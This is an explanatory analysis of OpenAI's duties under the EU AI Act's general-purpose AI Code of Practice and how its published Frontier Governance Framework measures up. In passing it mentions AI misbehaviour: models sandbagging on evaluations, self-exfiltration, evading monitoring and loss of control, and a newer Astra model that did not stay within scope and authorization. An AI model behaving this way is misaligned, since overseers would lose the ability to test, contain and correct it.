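# OpenAI's commitments under the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

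## What did OpenAI sign in July 2025, and what force does it have?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that make general-purpose AI models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. A company can follow the Code to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The Code came out on 10 July 2025. OpenAI announced that month that it intended to sign, and on 1 August it was on the European Commission's first list of signatories.

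Ten of the Code's twelve commitments are in its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to the makers of the most advanced models. The chapter requires OpenAI to explain to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, how it assesses and limits the most serious risks of the models it releases. The law and the Code are public, so anyone can read what OpenAI committed to do. Much of its explanation to the AI Office is confidential, so outsiders cannot always check how well it has met those commitments.

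### The law underneath

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Article 53 requires every provider of such a model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*.

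Extra duties apply to a smaller group, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The legal definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, limits systemic risk to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Such a risk must significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society at large, and it must be able to spread widely through products built on the model. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives two examples: a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and an autonomous model that escapes its makers' control.

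A model can enter the category in two ways under the European Commission's *Article 51*. The first is by having "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have these once its training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The second is by designation, which the Commission may use for a model below that threshold with equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can change the threshold as technology changes, but it is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments to the Act.

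A provider can challenge the presumption in the notice it must send the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. If the Commission rejects the challenge, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, according to the Commission's guidance on the scope of the rules.

Those notices go to the Commission, not to the public, but OpenAI's conduct gives some indication of what they contain. On its help page *EU AI Act*, OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its safety and security practices align with the Code and other emerging legal requirements. OpenAI would have had much less reason to write the framework if it thought none of its models carried systemic risk.

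Article 55 then puts four duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it fail;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, releasing it or using it;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay;
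- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

The article is short and does not specify which evaluations are good enough, how much risk is acceptable or how many days "without undue delay" allows. The Code exists largely to fill those gaps.

### Three chapters, two articles

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting over three rounds of consultation. The European Commission reports in its questions and answers on the Code that the process had more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and the member states.

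The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and concern every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists the chapter's ten commitments, which include adopting a written risk framework, analysing and mitigating each model's risks, and reporting on models and incidents to the AI Office.

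The Code's documentation and copyright commitments cover points (a) to (c) of Article 53, but no commitment covers point (d), which requires a public summary of training content. The AI Office issues a separate template for that summary. The Act requires providers to publish the summary whether or not they have signed the Code.

### From intention to signature

In its July 2025 post *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI announced its "intention to sign" the Code. This was conditional on the AI Board, which represents the member states, formally approving the current version in its upcoming adequacy assessment.

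OpenAI used most of its announcement to describe plans for European data centres, ChatGPT in Estonian secondary schools and national funds for start-ups, and to complain that regulation had too often been the focus in Europe. On safety, it cited existing practices: its Preparedness Framework, which is the company's own policy on severe risks, and its system cards, the public safety documents it issues when it launches models. It wrote that signing "reinforces" measures it had pioneered. OpenAI named no new safety measure that it would adopt because of the Code, so what it promised has to be read from the ten commitments in the chapter itself.

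On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the Code adequately covers Articles 53 and 55, according to *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by the digital-policy project CADE. The Commission states that the AI Board has also confirmed the Code's adequacy, which was the condition OpenAI had set. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported on 1 August that about 26 companies, including OpenAI, were among the first to sign.

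The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also includes OpenAI in its current list of signatories, with no chapter excluded. The list does not show when OpenAI sent its form or who signed it, although the Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) asked for the signature of someone with authority to bind the provider, such as a senior executive.

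Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral AI also signed the code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of it on 18 July 2025 (Khayat, *AI Act*).

The European Commission's list of full signatories shrank from 28 in April 2026 to 21 by September. The large developers all stayed, and the Commission gives no reason for the departures.

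### What a signature adds to the law

Article 55 binds OpenAI whether or not it signs the Code. The Code gives providers one way to show that they meet obligations they already have. The Commission states in its questions and answers that the Code "does not impose obligations".

The Act recognises two other ways to show compliance. A provider can follow a harmonised European standard, once one exists, or demonstrate "alternative adequate means" for the Commission to assess. Only the standard brings a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities start by assuming that the provider complies. The Code brings no such presumption, as the law firm DLA Piper noted when the text came out, in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's own objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".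 OpenAI could therefore carry out every measure in the chapter and the Commission could still, in principle, find that it had breached Article 55. Missing a measure also does not seem to breach the Act if OpenAI can show that it met the underlying duty some other way.

Signing mostly gives a provider an easier relationship with its regulator. In its guidance on signing, the European Commission promises to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code. A provider that does not sign has to report its own measures and explain why they suffice, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will understand less about how the provider works. If the Commission fines a provider, it may count commitments made under the Code in the provider's favour.

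In return, the AI Office can hold OpenAI to a much more specific standard. It can check whether OpenAI did a particular thing in the chapter by a particular deadline, whereas without the Code, a dispute over whether OpenAI had assessed its risks properly would depend on what "state of the art" means. This is probably the most important practical effect of the signature, and it helps the regulator at least as much as the company.

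The benefits of signing also depend on following the code. Article 55 requires alternative proof of compliance from providers who "do not adhere" to a code, and a company can sign without adhering. On a plain reading, a signatory that ignored the chapter would have to prove its compliance by other means, much as Meta must.

OpenAI may withdraw from the Code at any time, but it would still have to comply with Article 55 of the AI Act. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated text, so OpenAI's 2025 signature does not commit it to later versions.

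### The timetable and the lenient first year

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*.

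For the year in between, the Commission promised signatories some patience. In its guidance on signing, it writes that if signatories do not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider them to have broken the Code. It gives the chapter's cybersecurity measures as an example of something that may take time. In its general questions and answers, last updated on 20 July 2026, the Commission goes further and writes that the AI Office "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". In both documents, it treats such signatories as acting in good faith.

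The difference could matter in deciding whether a lapse in, say, October 2025 should count against OpenAI. The stronger wording suggests that it should not, at least where the lapse came from commitments OpenAI was still implementing. But this was a promise about how the regulator would behave, and Article 55 still applied in full throughout the year.

In the meantime, the AI Office received information from providers and held what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues, meetings meant to improve how providers assess and mitigate risk. The Commission calls these dialogues its first tool of choice, even though it can now demand documents and impose fines. That publication does not include what any one company told the Commission.

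GPT-4o and o3 were on the market well before August 2025, so OpenAI has until 2027 to bring them into compliance. OpenAI released GPT-5, its first flagship model under the new rules, on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began and six days after the company's name appeared on the list of signatories.

A provider might in theory argue that a new release merely continues an older model, despite its later launch date, because the Commission treats different stages of a model's development as one model. OpenAI's own statements contradict that argument for at least two later models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) gives 11 December 2025 as the date the model reached the EU market and states that it is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) also states that GPT-5.5 is not a modification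 or fine-tune of an earlier model.

The timing of those summaries also hints at how much the enforcement date mattered. In December 2025 the digital-rights group Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI had published only a very brief description of GPT-5's training data, with far less detail than the AI Office's template requires. The group suspected that providers were delaying until August 2026. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is marked as version 1 and dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release and three days before the AI Office could start issuing fines. The summary for GPT-5.5 is dated a day earlier.

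That is evidence about Article 53, not about the Safety and Security chapter, whose main documents go to the AI Office in private. It fits Open Future's suspicion that a duty without enforcement carried limited weight in the first year. The duty has been enforceable for GPT-5 and its successors since 2 August 2026.

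## What must OpenAI write, file and update under the chapter?

Under the chapter's ten commitments, OpenAI must write two main documents and send both to the AI Office. The company-wide Safety and Security Framework explains how OpenAI assesses systemic risks and decides which ones it can accept. The Model Report explains how OpenAI applied that method to a particular model. The chapter divides each commitment into numbered measures, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text.

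### The Safety and Security Framework

Under Measure 1.1, the Framework must describe OpenAI's processes for assessing and limiting systemic risk. It must also contain:

- the trigger points at which OpenAI will run lighter evaluations, such as a given amount of training compute or a wider release to users;
- the criteria for accepting a risk, including risk tiers (described levels of capability or risk), with a justification;
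- an outline of the safeguards OpenAI would need at each tier;
- forecasts of when OpenAI will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far;
- an account of whether and how governments and other outsiders influence its decisions to develop or release a model;
- the division of responsibility for systemic risk inside the company;
- the process for updating and approving the Framework.

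OpenAI can give the forecasts as date ranges or probability distributions, but it must state its assumptions and uncertainties. The forecasts may be among the most useful items for a regulator because they show how soon the company expects to need stronger safeguards.

The chapter does not include a template for the safety and security framework. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows what a framework might look like for an imaginary developer. METR warns that its example may not fully adhere to the Code.

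OpenAI must confirm the Framework no later than four weeks after it notifies the European Commission that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, and no later than two weeks before it releases the model. Confirming the Framework means obtaining the approvals that the company's own governance rules require. OpenAI must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation (Measure 1.4). The same deadline applies to updates, each of which needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why.

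OpenAI must also assess the Framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reason to believe that the Framework has become inadequate or that OpenAI is failing to follow it. The assessment must record any lapses since the previous assessment and the reasons for them, and include a plan to fix problems that could recur. The chapter sets no deadline for sending the assessment to the AI Office. The AI Office would probably have to ask for it unless it leads to an update of the Framework.

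### Which risks count

OpenAI must identify each model's systemic risks in two ways, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls a "two-track approach". One track is a fixed list of four risks that every provider must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier to develop or acquire.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
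- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.
- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.

OpenAI must also do its own search for further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and concentration of power. OpenAI then has to decide which of the risks it finds meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

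*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension among the drafters over whether risks to fundamental rights deserved as much concern as extreme risks. It notes that the four named risks barely mention those rights except under harmful manipulation. OpenAI must therefore consider discrimination, but it may conclude that a model's discrimination risk is not systemic and stop assessing it, which it cannot do with the risk of biological weapons.

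### Testing the model

For each risk it identifies, OpenAI must write scenarios of how the harm could happen (Measure 2.2). It must then gather background evidence, test the model, work out the pathways to harm, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be (Commitment 3). The estimate can be a rating, such as "moderate" or "critical", instead of a number.

Appendix 3 requires testers to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and to minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms on the tests. Results must be reproducible and a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the tests. Testers also need enough time, and the chapter gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

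Besides running its own tests, OpenAI must have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions (Appendix 3.5).

The first applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for that risk. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and OpenAI must not foresee any materially different risk scenario. A new flagship would rarely qualify, since it usually scores higher than its predecessors, but a smaller and cheaper model might. The reference model can be one released before the chapter, such as OpenAI's o3, even if it never went through the chapter's full assessment. OpenAI must still have no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

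The second exception applies if OpenAI cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. OpenAI may then go ahead without them, but must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

An evaluator counts as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on OpenAI. The chapter does not specify how much paid work would make an evaluator financially dependent. The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators' qualifications and independence, and presented it to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, participants suggested clarifying how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office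 says its position may change.

The AI Office is also considering a much closer form of outside testing. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) announces a January 2027 workshop on "embedded" evaluators, who would have employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The chapter does not explicitly require such access, but it requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations, so the standard could rise without a change to the text.

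Measure 3.5 requires OpenAI to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". This access must include the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators, which are one of the few parts of the testing regime that outsiders can check directly. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

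### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

OpenAI must define measurable risk tiers, based on the model's capabilities, for each of the four named risks. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. For other systemic risks, OpenAI can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. In both cases it must leave a safety margin, because tests can miss capabilities and users can get around safeguards.

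Under Measure 4.2, OpenAI may develop, release or use the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, OpenAI must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then reassess the risks.

As written, this is the strictest rule in the chapter, but OpenAI chooses the tiers and decides where unacceptable risk begins. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the Code requires companies to justify their criteria but leaves them discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. The paper's example is OpenAI's choice to count a model's refusals as successes in tests of dangerous capabilities. That choice is cautious and defensible, but another company could choose differently and get a different score from the same behaviour.

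*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026), by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a similar problem with biological risk evaluations, which are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological work, and a named response for each capability threshold.

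These criticisms seem right to me as far as the text goes.

The AI Office can challenge a weak justification, but it would be disputing OpenAI's reasoning rather than enforcing a fixed limit. The European Commission says the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code coherently. This may lead the companies to converge over time.

### Safeguards and security

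Commitment 5 requires OpenAI to use safety mitigations that keep working when people try to defeat them, for instance by jailbreaking the model (tricking it into ignoring its rules). The chapter suggests filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse some requests and limiting early access to vetted users. OpenAI can choose among these or use others.

Commitment 6, on theft and leaks, requires OpenAI to set a Security Goal stating which attackers its defences should stop. These must include outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. They must also include insiders, a term that covers a model trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. OpenAI would also have to include state-backed hackers, whom the chapter does not name, if it expects them to attack.

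Appendix 4 lists specific defences, such as strong encryption of stored model parameters and background checks on staff who could access them. OpenAI may replace a listed defence with another that achieves the same objective.

### The Model Report

OpenAI must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the EU market. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 require it to include:

- a description of the model, its training, its uses and its intended behaviour, including the system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation);
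- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each;
- the safety and security mitigations, including the limitations of the safety measures;
- any available reports from external evaluators, or a justification for not using any;
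- an outline of how OpenAI plans to develop the model over the next six months;
- developments that change the wider risk landscape, such as a model's reasoning becoming harder for people to read.

OpenAI may redact the report only where national security laws that apply to it, which could include American laws, require it to. It cannot withhold trade secrets, but the AI Office must keep them confidential. Providers send their documents through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission.

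OpenAI can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay, with its justification for proceeding and any changes to the risk landscape. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office receives the full test results. The chapter does not require OpenAI to wait for the AI Office to read or approve the report before releasing the model.

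OpenAI must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. Examples include a material change in the model's abilities or uses, a serious incident or near miss, and better test methods that cast doubt on earlier results. If OpenAI deliberately changes the model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. OpenAI must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days after the update is confirmed.

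OpenAI must also send an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. It need not do so if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools or other resources have not changed since the last report, if OpenAI will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every risk identified.

It is not always clear whether a release needs a new report or an update, because the Commission treats the stages of a model's development as one model. Those stages start with the large pre-training run, according to the Commission's guidelines as quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land. A product with a new name might therefore need only an updated report if OpenAI built it on an earlier pre-training run. The chapter also allows one report to cover several models if their risk assessments depend on each other.

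### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 requires OpenAI to assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. Measure 8.1 describes one arrangement that counts as compliance:

- a board committee or another suitable independent body oversees the risk;
- executives who run activities such as research or product development manage it;
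- at least one other executive, with no responsibility for those activities, supports and monitors their work;
- an internal audit function or its equivalent checks the whole system, with outside help where appropriate.

OpenAI can organise itself differently, but must then show that its structure meets the general requirement. It must also give the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power (Measure 8.2), and promote a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3). Signs of such a culture include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities.

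The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) focuses on Measure 8.1 because the need for clarification is greatest there. It interprets the measure through its wording, context and purpose, relates it to best practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers companies priorities and a detailed checklist. The priorities and checklist are recommendations, published five months after OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

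### What the public gets to see

Under Measure 10.1, OpenAI must keep detailed records of its models, evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after release and provide them to the AI Office on request. Measure 10.2 requires OpenAI to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

The summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. OpenAI may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It does not have to publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model. The measure sets no publication deadline, so a missing summary does not by itself prove a breach. Even when OpenAI publishes a summary, the full report may be inadequate.

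### A filing calendar for a hypothetical flagship

Suppose OpenAI learns on 4 January 2027 that a new flagship model will cross the compute threshold, and plans to release it in the EU on 1 June. It has to revise its Framework for the model, and the normal confirmation deadlines apply to the revision. On 1 September it gives the model a new tool that materially increases its capabilities. If OpenAI uses all the time available, and public holidays do not affect the count, the calendar looks like this:

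| Latest date in 2027 | What OpenAI must do | Basis | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January | Notify the Commission about the model | Article 52 | Nothing |
| 15 February | Confirm the revised Framework | Measure 1.1 | Nothing |
| 22 February | Give the AI Office the unredacted Framework | Measure 1.4 | A summary, if necessary |
| 1 June | Finish the full risk assessment and send the Model Report | Measures 1.2 and 7.7 | The release, and a summary of the report if necessary |
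| 22 June | Send the full Model Report, if it sent only an interim one on 1 June | Measure 7.7 | A summary, if necessary |
| 31 August | Complete and confirm the updated report on the new tool | Measure 7.6 | Nothing |
| 7 September | Give the AI Office the updated report | Measure 7.7 | A summary, if necessary |
| 1 December | Send a six-month update, unless an exception applies | Measure 7.6 | A summary, if necessary |

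The testing would have to start well before June. If the public call for evaluators and the tests each took 20 business days, OpenAI would need to open the call by about 6 April. The chapter gives those periods only as examples. A serious incident would trigger separate reporting deadlines under Commitment 9.

OpenAI might not have to file the December update. It could skip the update if the model had not changed since the September report, if a more capable model was less than a month away, or if a successor had already come out and the older model was no longer among OpenAI's most capable. GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5 by about four months. At that pace, the AI Office would learn about most new capabilities from reports on new models, not from six-month updates.

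## Does what OpenAI has published meet those duties?

As far as outsiders can tell, what OpenAI has published meets those duties only in part. The main evidence is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026. OpenAI calls it the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework, so anything missing from it may well be in the confidential version. But where OpenAI describes itself as doing less than the chapter requires, the confidential version could meet the requirement only by contradicting the summary.

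### One document for two laws

The Frontier Governance Framework also serves as the safety framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires from large developers. That law took effect at the start of 2026. It requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish and carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, Fortune, 2026). Commitments that OpenAI wrote into the framework for the EU Code can therefore also bind it under California law.

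The Frontier Governance Framework does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The two overlap but use different scales. The Preparedness Framework's top rating is "Critical", while the Frontier Governance Framework uses tiers numbered one to three.

OpenAI defines systemic risk there as a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, "including" the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The AI Act's definition has no such numbers and also covers harm to fundamental rights and society, which can build up over many small incidents. The word "including" leaves room for such harms, but OpenAI then lists only the chapter's four named risks. The chapter also requires a wider search for risks, such as discrimination or concentration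 of power, and OpenAI does not show the result. The Model Report has to describe that search, so the AI Office may have seen the description.

OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of the models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the Code. Its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. As described, this fits the chapter's oversight duty, but outsiders cannot tell whether the Irish board could stop a launch that OpenAI's American leadership wanted. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who decides about releases.

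### The ten months before May 2026

For almost ten months after the duties began on 2 August 2025, OpenAI had no public document written for the chapter. In that period, outsiders could read the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and the system cards. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared eight AI companies and also compared the Preparedness Framework with the Code's measures.

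It was a poor substitute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and found commitments too vague to show whether a company had kept them. Such vagueness was central to a dispute in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, but it conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

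No public source shows when the full Safety and Security Framework reached the AI Office. The May document is described as a summary, which implies that a full version existed by then. GPT-5.2 reached the EU market on 11 December 2025, so under the chapter's normal deadlines OpenAI had to confirm its Framework by 27 November and give the AI Office access by 4 December. If OpenAI missed those deadlines, the Commission's promise of patience in the first year may apply. Publishing the summary in May was not in itself a breach, because the chapter sets no date for publication.

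### The risk tiers

OpenAI's tiers, in shortened form, are:

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known attack methods | Gives small organisations substantial help, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
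| Chemical and biological | Gives little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention |
| Loss of control | Completes multi-step tasks below expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex work and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control |
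| Harmful manipulation | None | None | None |

OpenAI's heading for the second row includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but Tiers 2 and 3 describe only chemical and biological threats. OpenAI argues that building nuclear weapons requires scarce material and classified knowledge, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. The chapter allows for this difficulty by suggesting substitute tests for classified material. OpenAI says it will keep researching these risks with national security bodies.

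The cyber tiers have a newer problem. The chapter requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes a model at that level as able, when suitably equipped, to discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without a human directing it at every stage.

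That closely matches the description of Tier 3. If Astra is at Tier 3, no cyber tier is above it, so OpenAI needs to write a fourth. OpenAI might argue that Astra falls short of Tier 3, which refers to flaws "of all severity levels" in critical systems. The confidential Framework may also already contain a higher tier. But this is still the clearest reason to expect a revision since May.

### Manipulation and loss of control

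The chapter requires tiers for harmful manipulation, as it does for the other three named risks. OpenAI has published none for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". The chapter also requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm for every systemic risk. OpenAI writes that it currently makes these estimates for the other three risks, but that its method for manipulation is at an early stage.

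OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before it. This argument has some merit, because an influence operation depends on accounts, audiences and repetition, which are hard to reproduce in a test of the model alone. But the chapter requires monitoring in addition to tiers, and it lets a company use other criteria only for risks outside the four it names. The chapter's definition of this risk also covers personalised persuasion of important decision-makers and long conversations in which people do not notice the influence, both of which monitoring for coordinated campaigns could easily miss.

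The full Framework might contain manipulation tiers, but OpenAI's public account of its progress makes that unlikely. This is the clearest gap between the document and the chapter.

OpenAI has tiers for loss of control, but it calls them exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement. None of the three descriptions deals with self-improvement specifically. Calling a tier exploratory does not breach the chapter, and the science is young. But the tiers must be measurable, and a phrase such as "nuanced situational awareness" gives a tester little to measure. OpenAI says it decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model has reached a new tier. It does not publish those scores, so the confidential version could well meet the requirement.

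### Forecasts, safeguards and the limit of acceptable risk

The public document contains no forecast of when OpenAI will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached. The chapter requires that forecast in the full Framework but allows a company to leave it out of a summary, and a company has a commercial reason to do so.

The document also doesn't outline the safeguards needed at each tier. It describes safeguards in general terms and says OpenAI adjusts them to the model's capability. Some of the missing detail is in the Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards at the Critical level even for use inside the company.

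OpenAI's published text is less clear about how much risk the company will accept. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but does not say which combinations of tier and safeguards would be unacceptable. It decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI may have given the AI Office a more exact rule, but it would be very difficult to show from the public text alone that the company had broken its own limit.

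OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives some reassurance that its process affects its decisions. OpenAI says it leaves a safety margin by treating a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule that out. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) that it was treating Astra this way, more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports that in late September the company dropped the release of a newer Astra model that did not reliably stay "within scope and authorization". The chapter's rule on unacceptable risk calls for decisions of this kind, although neither announcement shows that OpenAI used its EU tiers to make them.

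### Outside experts and internal use

OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from external experts, including independent evaluators. The chapter requires independent external testing for each systemic risk unless one of its two exceptions applies, so "may" is too weak to meet this duty.

In practice OpenAI does more than this wording commits it to. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. This pilot is much more relevant to loss of control than to biological weapons or manipulation. The AI Office can check the rest in the Model Reports.

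The document's coverage of internal use is also narrow. OpenAI applies its process to released models and "in some cases internally", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. The chapter covers a model's whole life, including development, and defines "use" to include the company's own use. An employee's misuse of a powerful unreleased cyber model seems to fall outside OpenAI's public wording.

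Again, the company went further in practice with Astra. It encrypted the model's saved versions, monitored all internal work in which the model used tools, and initially restricted access, as described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It introduced some of these controls after a security incident in July 2026.

### How OpenAI says it will keep the documents current

OpenAI's rule for updating Model Reports is looser than the chapter's. The chapter requires an updated report every six months, with three exceptions. OpenAI promises only to "determine whether to update" at that interval, and it lists similar exceptions.

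The first exception differs most. Under the chapter, OpenAI can skip the update only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools or other resources have not changed. OpenAI's version requires only that the capabilities have not *materially* changed. OpenAI might therefore skip the six-month update for a model that had become more deceptive or gained a new tool, though it separately promises an update when new uses or integrations materially increase risk. The AI Office can still hold a signatory to the chapter's wording.

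OpenAI releases flagship models so often that the six-month rule may rarely require it to update their Model Reports. It released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks later, in mid-November. If it filed a Model Report for GPT-6 Astra on launch day, the six-month update would be due on 3 March 2027, but that duty lapses once the model is no longer among OpenAI's most capable. The update for GPT-6.2 Astra would be due in mid-May 2027, and a successor may well replace it before then.

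The AI Office should still receive many documents. GPT-6.2 Astra needed either its own Model Report or an update to the earlier one, depending on whether it counts as a new model. Changes between launches can also require an update. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. If dots materially changed how people use Astra, OpenAI had to update the Model Report before releasing them. Whether it did so is not public.

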